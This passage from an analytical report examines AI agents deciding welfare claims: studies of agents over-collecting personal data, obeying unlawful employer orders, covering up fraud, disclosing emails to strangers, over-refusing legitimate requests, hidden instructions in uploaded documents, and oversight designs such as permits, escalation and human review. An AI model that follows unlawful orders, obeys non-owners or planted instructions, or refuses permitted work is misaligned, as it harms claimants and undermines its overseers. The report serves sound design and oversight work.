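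These participants were dealing with a few cents, far less than a welfare budget, and they kept the proceeds, which a manager would not. Still, a manager can tell an agent to reduce overpayments by 10% without having to write "refuse valid claims". The Robodebt scheme also started with a savings target, though its designers had to specify the averaging rule.

All four models are now old, and their successors may refuse more often or less often. GPT-4, which Köbis and colleagues describe as a legacy model, responded to the warnings much better than the newer models tested.

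### Unlawful instructions from an employer

An agency's agent is more likely to receive an unlawful instruction from its own organisation than from a taxpayer, and the instruction may look ordinary. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on routine requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law, in six areas including data protection and discrimination. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55% of runs and the worst in 38%. Adding the text of the relevant law to Gemini's instructions made hardly any difference.

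The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers wrote 60 requests by hand and expanded them to 600 by generating variations, which lowered their quality. In the worst area, agents called the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers had to discard the rest. They also scored only the agent's first response. But *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports a similar pattern on a different legal test, LARA. Instructions to comply with the law raised the scores, but not enough to make agents comply reliably.

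Pressure from superiors seems to make agents behave worse. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that when language models played bosses and subordinates, the subordinates were more likely to follow unsafe requests from their superiors. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes purchasing agents that were required to choose certified suppliers but broke this rule when an uncertified one was cheaper. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), agents working for a company helped cover up fraud and violent crime.

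*Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports better results. It tested models on routine corporate actions that circumstances make unlawful, such as editing a document during an investigation. The best models consistently refused the unlawful requests and carried out the lawful ones, but results varied a lot between models and scenarios. This test seems the closest match to welfare work, where averaging a yearly income is an ordinary calculation that becomes unlawful only because of what the statute requires.

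None of these experiments involves instructing an agent to apply an unlawful administrative rule to a benefit or tax case. The nearest is *The Dictatorship Eval*, which examines how models respond to authoritarian requests. Its author warns that it cannot show what a government insider with special access to the model could achieve. This limitation matters here because an agency writes its agent's standing instructions and can reword them until the agent complies. For example, an agent that refuses to "take money from people who owe nothing" might still agree to "apply the standard income calculation".

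Refusing too much is also a problem. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families with requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and found that they declined 75% of the time, even when they engaged with the reasons the rule was defective. A parent's personal agent with the same habit might discourage her from resisting an unlawful debt, though helping someone evade a rule is different from helping them appeal. When an agency's own agent receives a doubtful instruction, the best response is often to pass it to someone with authority. *DiscernBench* (2026) accordingly treats escalation as a separate option from cooperating and refusing.

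An agent also has to distinguish people who are entitled to instruct it from those who are not. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. A welfare agent that behaved this way could disclose a claimant's records to a stranger who politely asked about "my claim", because the request would not look suspicious.

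### Findings that recur across designs

The most reliable finding is that written guidance helps, but many violations remain. Zhang and colleagues' best instruction removed less than half of the over-collection. Biéchy and colleagues' best combination removed half of the unnecessary use of confidential sources, and the legal text in Lichkovski and colleagues' test had almost no effect. The three groups used different models, tasks and definitions of a violation, so the way one group labelled violations cannot explain the pattern.

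There is also good evidence that task completion is a poor indicator of how an agent handled the data. Studies by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both found agents that finished most of their work but still took or passed on too much data.

There is less support for the idea that better agents are worse for privacy. Zhang and colleagues' results fit it, but on Hu and colleagues' adapted cases, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest task success and the lowest over-disclosure, while GLM 5.1 did worst on both. An agency therefore has no good reason to choose a weak model in the hope that it will disclose less. Only one test supports the finding about tickets and handoff notes, though the mechanism is simple and the effect is large.

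These percentages should not be applied to a real welfare office. Only two of Hu and colleagues' 23 synthetic fields, tax filing and government services, relate to government work, and they warn against reading their results as rates of real incidents. Models released since these tests may score differently. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest uneven progress. Over-collection fell from 28% with GPT-4.1 to 21% with GPT-5.1, which also completed slightly more tasks. It fell only from 52% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 48% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed fewer tasks.

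Real conditions could raise or lower these rates. A register that rejects unauthorised queries would prevent some of the over-collection that these tests allowed. But real cases are less tidy than the invented ones. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes failures in which the agent cannot see the facts that decide whether a disclosure is proper, such as who the recipient is or what a document is for. In a welfare office, those facts may be in a data-sharing agreement, a staff directory or a court order on another system. If the parent has left a violent partner, the address is still routine information for almost everyone who handles the claim, and the agent may have no way of knowing that one person on the distribution list is the partner's brother.

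## Studies of officials who review automated decisions

A caseworker who knows the family might notice the brother's name on the distribution list and stop the letter. Governments rely on officials to catch such errors when they have them review an agent's actions before they affect a citizen, and data protection law often requires this review. Researchers have long studied whether reviewers catch errors, and it seems to depend on what they can see besides the computer's advice.

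### Before language models

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three Dutch experiments published in 2023, two with citizens (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the expert group in any of the experiments.

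The second experiment found a different bias. Citizens followed predictions of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had recently made them more alert to discrimination. These results suggest that officials do not defer to algorithms more than to human experts, but they do not show that officials catch errors, since people may defer too much to both.

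Green (2021) was much more pessimistic in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed the official's discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies expected. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which put more people in jail. Explaining the algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

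At least one field study found evidence against over-reliance on automated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when Allegheny County's child welfare system had displayed some incorrect risk scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones. Staff also had other information about the families, which participants in many laboratory experiments lack. Earlier research reviewed in the paper links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure, both normal in a welfare office.

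### Right and wrong advice from a chatbot

The best recent evidence on language-model advice in welfare work is Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), *LLMs in social services*. The researchers gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food stamp benefit, to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 worked without chatbot suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set how many of the suggestions were wrong.

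The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% for caseworkers whose chatbot was almost always right. To isolate the effect of bad advice, the researchers also compared answers to the 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Questions | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
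| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Caseworkers who saw wrong advice from their chatbot did slightly worse than random guessing, which would have scored 20% to 25%. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

The table also shows how accurate a chatbot has to be before it helps. Across all 35 questions, right advice adds about 35 percentage points and wrong advice removes about 20, so the chatbot does more good than harm if it is right more than about 36% of the time. On the easy questions, right advice adds only 10 points and wrong advice removes 45, so the chatbot has to be right about 81% of the time. The 81% figure is uncertain because it rests on four questions, but the reasoning still supports the conclusion that advice is riskiest where officials already know the answer.

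Current models do not clearly pass that threshold. The top model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a different test of help with SNAP, scored 76.93% on 12 October 2026.

Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 seconds without it, so it saved almost no time. They also ignored much of its correct advice, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when every suggestion was right. The same people can therefore trust a chatbot too little as well as too much.

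These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They also cover many programmes and could not look anything up during the test, so an eligibility official who could consult the manual would probably be better at rejecting wrong advice. Caseworkers may also use the chatbot less consistently in practice. In a pilot run by Nava, the company that built the chatbot behind the study, about 65% of caseworkers with access used it, and use declined over time.

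### Officials who edit a draft

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send follow-up questions. The model suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the official could edit. Each official worked on past claims, using the model every other week. The trial produced 788 drafts, and six senior or quality-assurance staff compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

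All eight officials called the tool useful, but it did not improve average quality, and it saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. There was no sign of automation bias. Officials sent the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the assessors clearly preferred the edited drafts to the model's own.

The officials improved on the model, which is encouraging, but conditions were unusually good. Managers had helped to choose the participants, who had no backlog to clear. Even without the model, their questions were usually better than those Colorado had originally sent in the same cases, so taking part in a trial may have made them more careful. The task also differed from approving a refusal. An official can judge whether a question is relevant by reading it, but cannot tell from the words "income above the ceiling" whether the agent opened the payslip.

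AI can help more when it directs reviewers to evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that provides citations to help reviewers check whether a court should rule against people who have not answered a debt lawsuit. Reviewers who used it made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the legal requirements, and the tool cut review time by 24% to 34%. A similar tool could show a caseworker the wage recorded in the register next to the wage on the payslip.

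### Checking what an agent did

Reviewing an agent is harder than reviewing a single answer, because the mistake may lie in a step the agent took or skipped. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced "silent defects", faulty work that appeared to run properly. Participants who missed these defects were often very confident, and they tended to make general checks that could not have revealed the fault. A comparable defect in welfare would be an agent assessing a claim without opening the claimant's payslip.

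Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who read a detailed list of an agent's actions still missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. An agency therefore could not rely on its staff's confidence to judge whether such a display made their reviews more accurate.

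Neither experiment involved welfare officials. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks or theory. There is still no large trial in which officials review an agent's real benefit decisions.

### One approval for an agent that keeps acting

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials in AI-related roles to learn how public bodies supervise their digital systems. Each official came from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). In these agencies, separate units check data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and they can veto a project. Project teams consult these units at specific points, such as when they start a project, use a new kind of data or add a feature. Once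 a unit has approved a system, supervision largely stops.

This suits a program that does the same thing every day, but an agent's behaviour may change in important ways without any such event. Suppose a data protection officer approves the welfare agent's access to the earnings, address and parking-permit registers. Months later, the agent starts using parking permits to infer disabilities. Nobody consults the officer, because the agency has not started a project or connected a new register.

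Sending every step for approval would not work either. An agent that handles 200 claims a day with ten lookups each would generate 2,000 daily requests, and the officials said communication with the approval units was already slow. Some said teams cut back their plans before consulting the units. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the departments that use agents to do most of the daily supervision, with some central co-ordination. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also argues for supervising agents while they work.

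The people who would do this job are poorly prepared for it. The interviewees described colleagues with heavy workloads and limited digital skills. A multi-country survey, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), found that frontline staff are less familiar with the rules on generative AI than their colleagues are, although they use it no less. The interviews are thin evidence. All six officials came from one AI course that Schmitz co-ordinated. They described oversight of existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are mostly inference.

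### Who appeals

Appeals are meant to correct errors that reviewers miss. According to UK government figures from around 2019, people appealed against roughly one in ten decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and tribunals sided with the claimant in about seven in ten of the appeals they heard. This success rate cannot be taken as the error rate for all decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist and tribunals often hear new evidence. The appeal rate is a share of all decisions, including correct ones, so it does not measure how many wronged people appealed.

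Audits are better for finding errors that nobody challenges. Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect. The figure covers "case and procedural" errors, so some of those households may have received a faulty notice but been ineligible anyway. Even so, it suggests that a low number of appeals is poor evidence that an agency's refusals are correct.

Green points out that people who do not appeal often lack the knowledge or means to do so. SNAP applicants interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) struggled with the bureaucratic language of decision letters, and one hoped that a language model could find the problem and help with an appeal. A letter can also mislead by omitting some of the reasons for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) warns that an applicant who learns only one of three reasons may fix that problem,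 reapply and be refused again.

Delay also discourages people from challenging decisions. In 2017, injured US veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimated 7% died while waiting. A parent who needs this month's rent may sensibly borrow the money or move instead of appealing.

### What happens to 2,000 errors

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 benefit decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Officials review every decision and catch 40% of the 2,000 errors, which leaves 1,200. One in ten of the people still affected appeals and wins, which corrects another 120. The remaining 1,080 errors stand. These rates are illustrative, but they make it possible to compare improvements:

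| Change | Errors that stand |
|---|---|
| None | 1,080 |
| One in five appeals and wins, instead of one in ten | 960 |
| The agent errs in 1% of decisions, instead of 2% | 540 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors, instead of 40% | 360 |

In theory, doubling the reviewers' catch rate helps most, because it cuts the share of errors they miss from 60% to 20%. It is also the least plausible change, since Green notes that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. If better training and more time raised the catch rate only to 60%, 720 errors would stand, more than if the agent's own error rate were halved. Reviewers would have to catch 70% of errors to match the effect of that halving. For most agencies, making the agent more accurate is probably the better first investment.

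The calculation also overstates the benefit of review, because it assumes that officials never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they wrongly changed just 1% of the agent's 98,000 correct decisions, they would create 980 new errors while fixing 800. An agency that measures only the errors its reviewers catch could therefore believe that review is working when it is adding more errors than it removes.

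Doubling the number of successful appeals corrects only 120 more cases if the agency treats each appeal separately. But suppose half of the 1,200 missed errors have the same cause, such as the agent ignoring payslips in a certain file format. If the first few appeals led the agency to find this fault and reopen every affected case, it would correct 600 errors. If one in ten of the other 600 were corrected on appeal, 540 would remain, the same number as if the agent's error rate had halved. The Robodebt department never took this step, although it repeatedly lost appeals.

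### When human review is worth having

Catching errors is only one reason for human review. A court can question an official, who can answer for a decision in a way that an agent cannot. Officials can also use discretion where the law allows it. If a parent missed a deadline because their child was in hospital, the agent may be right that the form was late, but a caseworker may still be right to accept it.

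Language models do not yet seem ready to take over such judgments. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace themes through case notes but could not correctly identify which notes concerned a family's goals, especially in complex cases. *Street-Level AI* (2025) found that models' rankings of homeless households changed between runs, differed between models and did not match the vulnerability scores that homelessness services use. The mismatch does not show which ranking was better, but a household's priority should not change because a model is run again.

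Green objects that the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had made a mistake, but the department's leaders had chosen the system. A welfare agency could similarly blame the caseworker who approved the decision to refuse the parent, even if the caseworker had only two minutes to review it and a summary that left out the payslip.

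Both arguments can be right about different offices. Review protects people when the official can see the original evidence, has time to read it and may depart from the agent's proposal without penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that officials should form their own view before seeing the recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and have a sample of their agreements audited. These measures take time, which removes some of the savings that made the agent attractive. Without them, an official's signature mostly protects the agency, especially where the fault lies in a rule that reviewers have to apply.

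Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their proposed form of review works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. The requirement could also delay a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it assists, so the agency's evidence should include how often those officials make mistakes on the same cases without the tool.

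## System designs that limit what an agent can do

Reviewers will miss some of an agent's errors, so it makes sense to build systems that prevent those errors. An instruction not to open health records works only if the language model follows it, and laboratory tests found many violations even after such instructions. A health register that rejects the agent's query protects the records however the model behaves.

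Data minimisation is the easiest duty to enforce outside the model, because software can block a query or return less data. Purpose limitation is harder to enforce, because software can check that a query belongs to an open case and an approved purpose, but not how the agent uses the answer afterwards. To protect the right to challenge decisions, software can hold back a refusal letter that lacks reasons and continue a payment while the recipient replies, but it can't make the agency take the reply seriously.

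### A permit for one case

The idea of tying access to a purpose is older than language models. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, traces it to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose to the data and check it at each access. X-Road's permissions are coarser, because an agency with access to a service can use it for any person at any time.

Suppose the parent's request opens a new case. The agency's case system, which is ordinary software, gives the agent a digital permit. The permit names the family and the purpose, which is to decide rent support under the housing statute. It also lists the registers the agent may query (address, earnings and benefits) and the fields and months it may read in each. It expires after 30 days or when the case closes. Every query must include the permit, and the register's own server checks it before answering. Queries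 to the health register or about a neighbour fail. The agent also can't infer a disability from tax deductions and parking permits, because its permit doesn't cover those records.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends limiting an agent's access in two layers. The agent's role sets the most it can ever access, and each task allows only part of that. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns each request into a short-lived certificate that restricts which of its existing tools an agent can use. The paper acknowledges that the certificate does not prove that later uses of the data fit the original purpose. An agent could still use what it learned from a rent claim in a fraud check.

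*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes starting a fresh agent for each task, with a filter that passes on only the data the task needs and a human who approves any further access. *Purpose IR* (2026) distinguishes data that an agent may use to work out an answer from data that it may keep. For example, the parent's payslip might show sick pay or union dues. The agent has to read the page to find the wage, but it needs to keep only the wage, the month and a reference to the document in memory.

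### Asking for an answer instead of a file

For a fixed rent payment, the agent can ask the tax board whether a person's income is within the €2,000 ceiling and get a "yes" or "no" instead of the wage. The tax board has to set the ceiling itself, because an agent that could choose the figure could work out the wage. It could ask whether the wage was below €2,048, then try €1,024 or €3,072 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so 12 questions would reveal any wage up to €4,095 to the exact euro.

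A bare "no" also makes errors harder to spot. If the register still holds the parent's old full-time wage, the parent would get a "no", and neither the agent nor a caseworker could see that the figure was out of date. The answer should include the month it refers to. If the agency then proposes a refusal, the parent needs the wage figure to dispute it. The tax board could release the figure directly into the letter at that point, so that it leaves the register only when somebody may need to challenge it.

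### Knowing in advance what a task needs

A permit works only if someone can list the necessary data beforehand. This is fairly easy for phone apps because each has a limited function. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can perform many functions, and that the person giving it a task may have no security expertise.

Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, discuss the same difficulty for personal agents. A request in ordinary language doesn't specify which data it requires, and an agent may discover what it needs only partway through the task. Under their default, an agent may use only the data necessary for the user's task unless the user agrees to more. Existing products fall well short of this. In October 2026 they audited the documented settings of 30 AI products from 18 companies.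 Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising, and only six of the 30 let users opt out of having people read their conversations.

Kochar and colleagues also built eight prototypes. In one, an agent booked a weekend trip in six actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket and sending passport details. Under the platform's default settings, four of the six ran without the user's approval. Under the user's own preferences, the agent had to ask before any action the user had not already allowed, and it did not act if nobody answered. In another prototype, tools added by a software update stayed off until the user approved them. The prototypes show that such controls are feasible, but the researchers did not measure how often they fail.

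When an agent that handles welfare claims lacks the data it needs, it should pass the case to an official rather than decline to act, because a parent whose claim isn't processed may be unable to pay the rent. Declining is a safe default for an agent that books travel, since the user only goes without a ticket.

This rule also addresses much of the objection that strict limits cause wrong refusals. Benefit statutes usually say which facts matter, so an agency can write a good list for common claims. It will do worse with unusual ones, such as a claim from a parent whose wages come from abroad. If the list is sufficient for 95% of 10,000 claims a year, and each of the other 500 takes an official half an hour, the agency needs 250 extra hours, or nearly seven weeks of one person's time, which seems reasonable. The official could add a missing field to one permit, and frequent requests for the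 same field would show that the list needs changing.

The agency may define the purpose so broadly that the permit blocks nothing. "Administering social security" could justify a query to nearly every register. Kochar and colleagues observe that companies do this with purposes such as "improving services", and propose tying access to the task the user has authorised instead. That works for the parent's claim but not for a fraud check, which no claimant requests. For those checks, the list of purposes and fields should come from a published law or regulation, and the tax board should hold its own copy so that the welfare agency cannot widen it alone. Access controls cannot fix a vague purpose written by the legislature.

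### Rewriting what the agent sends

Permits limit what an agent reads. Li and Xu (2026) built ToolMinimize, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and rewrites each outgoing message to limit what the agent passes on. In their example, a user asks about the weather near a cancer hospital. The agent tries to send the weather service the hospital's name and street address, and ToolMinimize replaces them with "New York, NY". It can also delete a field, shorten a value or substitute an invented one.

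The program gives each message a privacy risk score by adding up the scores of the sensitive items in it. Necessary items score zero. For each unnecessary item, the program multiplies the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4, by the recipient's exposure rating, which ranges from 0.2 for software on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data contract. In the weather example, the hospital scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10, which the rewrite reduces to zero.

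Li and Xu ran 90 scenarios on three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which produced 307 tool calls. ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. Every rewritten call still had the fields its tool required, but when the researchers ran 20 tasks to the end with mock services, four failed because ToolMinimize had removed an address that a map service needed. It also raised four false alarms on 20 harmless tasks.

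The reductions also cover only the sensitive items that the program detected, and it let the others through unchanged. In its standard form it found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and an add-on for recognising names raised this to 73.9%.

A welfare agency would have trouble with the fields where agents leak most. The basic version treats the whole body of an email as necessary, so it would leave the medical note in the parent's handoff message. An optional extension removes details the task doesn't need, but it returns that decision to a language model. The agency should also turn off invented values, because they could end up in an official record.

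Rewriting has a large advantage over blocking. In Li and Xu's comparison, a method that blocked every call carrying highly sensitive data to an outside tool stopped 97% of the tasks. Benefit claims nearly always contain such data.

### Reading, proposing and executing

The permit lets the agent read. A second permission lets it propose a decision by filling in a form that lists each fact with its source and date. Only a separate payment program can carry out the decision, and the agent has no password for that program.

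Ordinary code applies the entitlement rules between the proposal and the payment. The language model reads the parent's payslip and enters "€1,700, March". The code compares this with the ceiling, checks that the form accounts for every document the parent uploaded, and looks for conflicting entries. It finds a conflict because the tax board had answered that the income for February was not below the ceiling. The code therefore blocks a refusal and sends both entries to a caseworker, who accepts the payslip. The family qualifies, and the payment program pays. If the agent had skipped the payslip, the code would have rejected the form as incomplete.

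Coded rules can also be wrong, as Colorado's and Robodebt's were, but their errors are easier to find and undo than those made when a model interprets the statute case by case.

A system can let decisions that help people take effect at once, but it should delay harmful ones. Suppose the agent proposes to stop 1,000 payments of €400 a month and is right about 900 of them. Waiting a month costs the agency €360,000 in payments to people who no longer qualify, some of which it may recover, and spares 100 families the loss of €400 each. Those families would lose only €40,000 in total, but a family that misses the rent can lose its home, which costs far more than €400. The case for waiting also strengthens quickly if the agent is less accurate.

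A delay does not help someone whose first claim the agent would refuse, because that person is already waiting for money. The agency should immediately send the claimant the reasons for the proposed refusal and keep the claim open for a reply.

### Which agent is asking, and for whom

A register cannot enforce a permit without knowing which agent is using the permit. If the parent uses a personal agent, the welfare agency also needs proof that this agent acts for the parent. Estonia has two official projects on this problem.

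In June 2026, the Estonian Government announced that the prime minister backed "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies or organisations (*Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*). An agent's owner could restrict it to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a financial limit. At present, people may have to give an assistant access to everything they can access themselves.

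The other project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, concerns how a public service checks an agent's authority. It separates retrieving information, performing actions, and giving approval or a signature. Permission to retrieve information should not imply permission to act, and authorising an agent to do a task does not settle who has to sign. For example, the parent's agent might fetch the benefit file and fill in the application, but leave the signature to the parent. People must also be able to withdraw an agent's authority. The project has €1 million in funding and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. Its designers have not yet settled the architecture and plan to test one complete service.

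An identity code would help the agency find the person responsible for an agent, but it would not show that the agent is competent. Nor would it settle who pays for the agent's mistakes by itself.

### Logs that do not become a second file

For the parent's claim, each log entry should record the case, the purpose, the legal basis, the query and the result, even if the result was a refusal. The case system can copy the purpose and legal basis from the permit, so the agent cannot invent a justification afterwards.

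An AI agent's activity log at a welfare agency would show who asked for help with the rent, when their working hours fell and which documents they sent. Thousands of these entries would amount to a detailed file on poor families. Kochar and colleagues treat an agent's activity record as personal data that needs its own limits. In one of their prototypes, an agent sent questions to eight websites. The sites that honoured the user's privacy preference kept no records, but the AI provider's log of the agent's queries hardly changed. A welfare agency that rents its model from a supplier should therefore prohibit the supplier from keeping a copy of the log.

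The agency can also record less. It needs to record the value of any fact the decision rests on, because the register may change before an appeal. For everything else, the field name is usually enough. Officials should need a permit to search the log, just as the agent does to search a register, and the agency should delete the entries once the time for appeals and audits has passed. A short retention period would hurt people who discover an error years later, as many Robodebt victims did. Giving claimants a copy of the entries behind a decision would reduce that problem.

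### What is left to the model

Even with these controls, the model has to read free text. A landlord's letter may say that the rent "goes up after Easter", which code alone can't turn into a date and an amount. The model may misread it, so the caseworker should see the original sentence beside the entry. Uploaded documents can also contain hidden instructions, such as an order to approve the claim. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes tight permissions as necessary but not sufficient against such attacks. An agent that can only propose actions can do less damage if it is tricked.

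Unusual cases also need judgement, at least to recognise that they are unusual. For example, a parent who sleeps at a relative's home four nights a week may not fit either option on the form. The model can describe the situation and pass it on only if it first detects the problem, and a permit cannot ensure that it does.

### An instruction to average incomes

The agent may also receive an instruction that looks unlawful. Suppose a manager tells it to check last year's rent support against yearly incomes, although the statute counts each month separately. The parent earned €2,600 a month for the first six months and €1,700 a month for the last six, and correctly received support only in the last six. The average is €2,150 a month, which is above the ceiling, so the agent would demand all six payments back if it followed the instruction.

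*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the agent should refuse to break the law. A human official who breaks the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit, and a government that wants to break the law needs many officials to co-operate. Obedient agents would weaken both checks. The article expects models to read statutes and court rulings, rather than relying on programmers to translate a few laws into code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent assessment, explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, which assumes that people acting for others keep their own duty to obey the law.

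Existing law places duties on persons, however, so it is unclear how an AI agent could break it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling agents to follow the law with saying that "cows should follow the law", and proposes giving agents legal duties of their own. It is also unclear how an agent should settle a disputed point of law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it predict what a court would decide, but courts never rule on many of the rules that bind governments. For years, for example, no court gave a binding ruling on Australia's averaging rule. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, also report the concern that somebody has to choose how agents interpret statutes, and that agents would then apply that choice automatically on a large scale.

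The opposite position is that the agent should defer to officials, who answer to courts and parliament. The US General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, leaned this way in March 2026 when it drafted a contract clause under which an AI system "must not refuse" certain requests, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The ban covered refusals based on a supplier's own policies, and the licence was for "any lawful Government purpose", so the clause did not require the system to obey unlawful orders. The June draft dropped the ban, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains. The final rules took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

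Under a third approach, the agent pauses the harmful step, sends its doubt to a named official and records the answer. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an agent's freedom to disobey should match its level of autonomy. On that view, pausing suits an agent that only proposes decisions better than refusing does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies a risk for government departments that an agent raises a debt without a basis in the statute and nobody can show that any officer made the decision. Recording the official's answer also addresses this risk.

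| Agent's response | If averaging is unlawful | If averaging is lawful and the agent is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No debts, unless staff reword the order or change the model | The agency cannot use the agent to collect valid debts |
| Defer | False debts go out at once | The agency collects on time |
| Pause, escalate and record | No debts until a named official confirms the order | Collection starts late |

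Pausing seems the best response to a doubtful instruction because pausing wrongly does much less harm than complying wrongly. A valid debt is still owed after a two-week delay, whereas complying for two weeks at Robodebt's peak rate of 20,000 letters a week would send letters to 40,000 people. Once a court has ruled against a practice, the agent should refuse it outright, and the payment program can enforce this by rejecting any debt that lacks monthly figures.

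Robodebt officials carried on despite lawyers' warnings and misled the Ombudsman, so escalation alone would probably not have stopped the scheme. The agent must therefore also send its query to someone outside the department, such as an ombudsman, who receives the original instruction rather than the department's account of it. The debts should stay on hold until that person replies.

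## Testing an agent before it handles real cases

Permits, payment locks and escalation rules can all fail, so an agency needs to know how its agent behaves before a family's rent depends on it. It cannot just rely on an existing benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a method for scoring them. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for language-model agents and found no benchmark that met all its criteria for public-sector use.

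### What existing benchmarks leave out

The researchers derived their criteria from theories of public administration. A useful benchmark should link its tasks into a process, because later steps in office work depend on earlier ones. If the agent misreads a parent's wage, the calculation and the letter will be wrong too. An agent that gets each of five linked steps right 98% of the time completes only about 90% of cases correctly.

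Each test task should also be realistic, and so should the mix of tasks, because deciding claims takes up only a small part of officials' time. Studies of the Dutch and Michigan scandals often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps around it. The tasks should come from the public sector or follow equally strict rules, and the results should include cost and how fairly the agent treats different groups.

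Fairness is the largest gap, with only 1.9% of the papers reporting it. Cost appeared in 20.7%, and one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested linked processes specific to the public sector, covering courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but none of the eight covered benefit claims or tax returns. ToolPrivacyBench does include tax filing, but its cases are invented.

A language model sorted most of the papers, and its labels were imperfect. In a sample that the researchers also labelled by hand, it classed 15% of papers as public-sector work and they classed 24%, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The finding that no benchmark met every criterion is safer, because so few papers reported fairness at all. A public benchmark also cannot include an agency's own registers, permits and letter templates, so the agency would have to build some of its tests itself even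 if the research improved.

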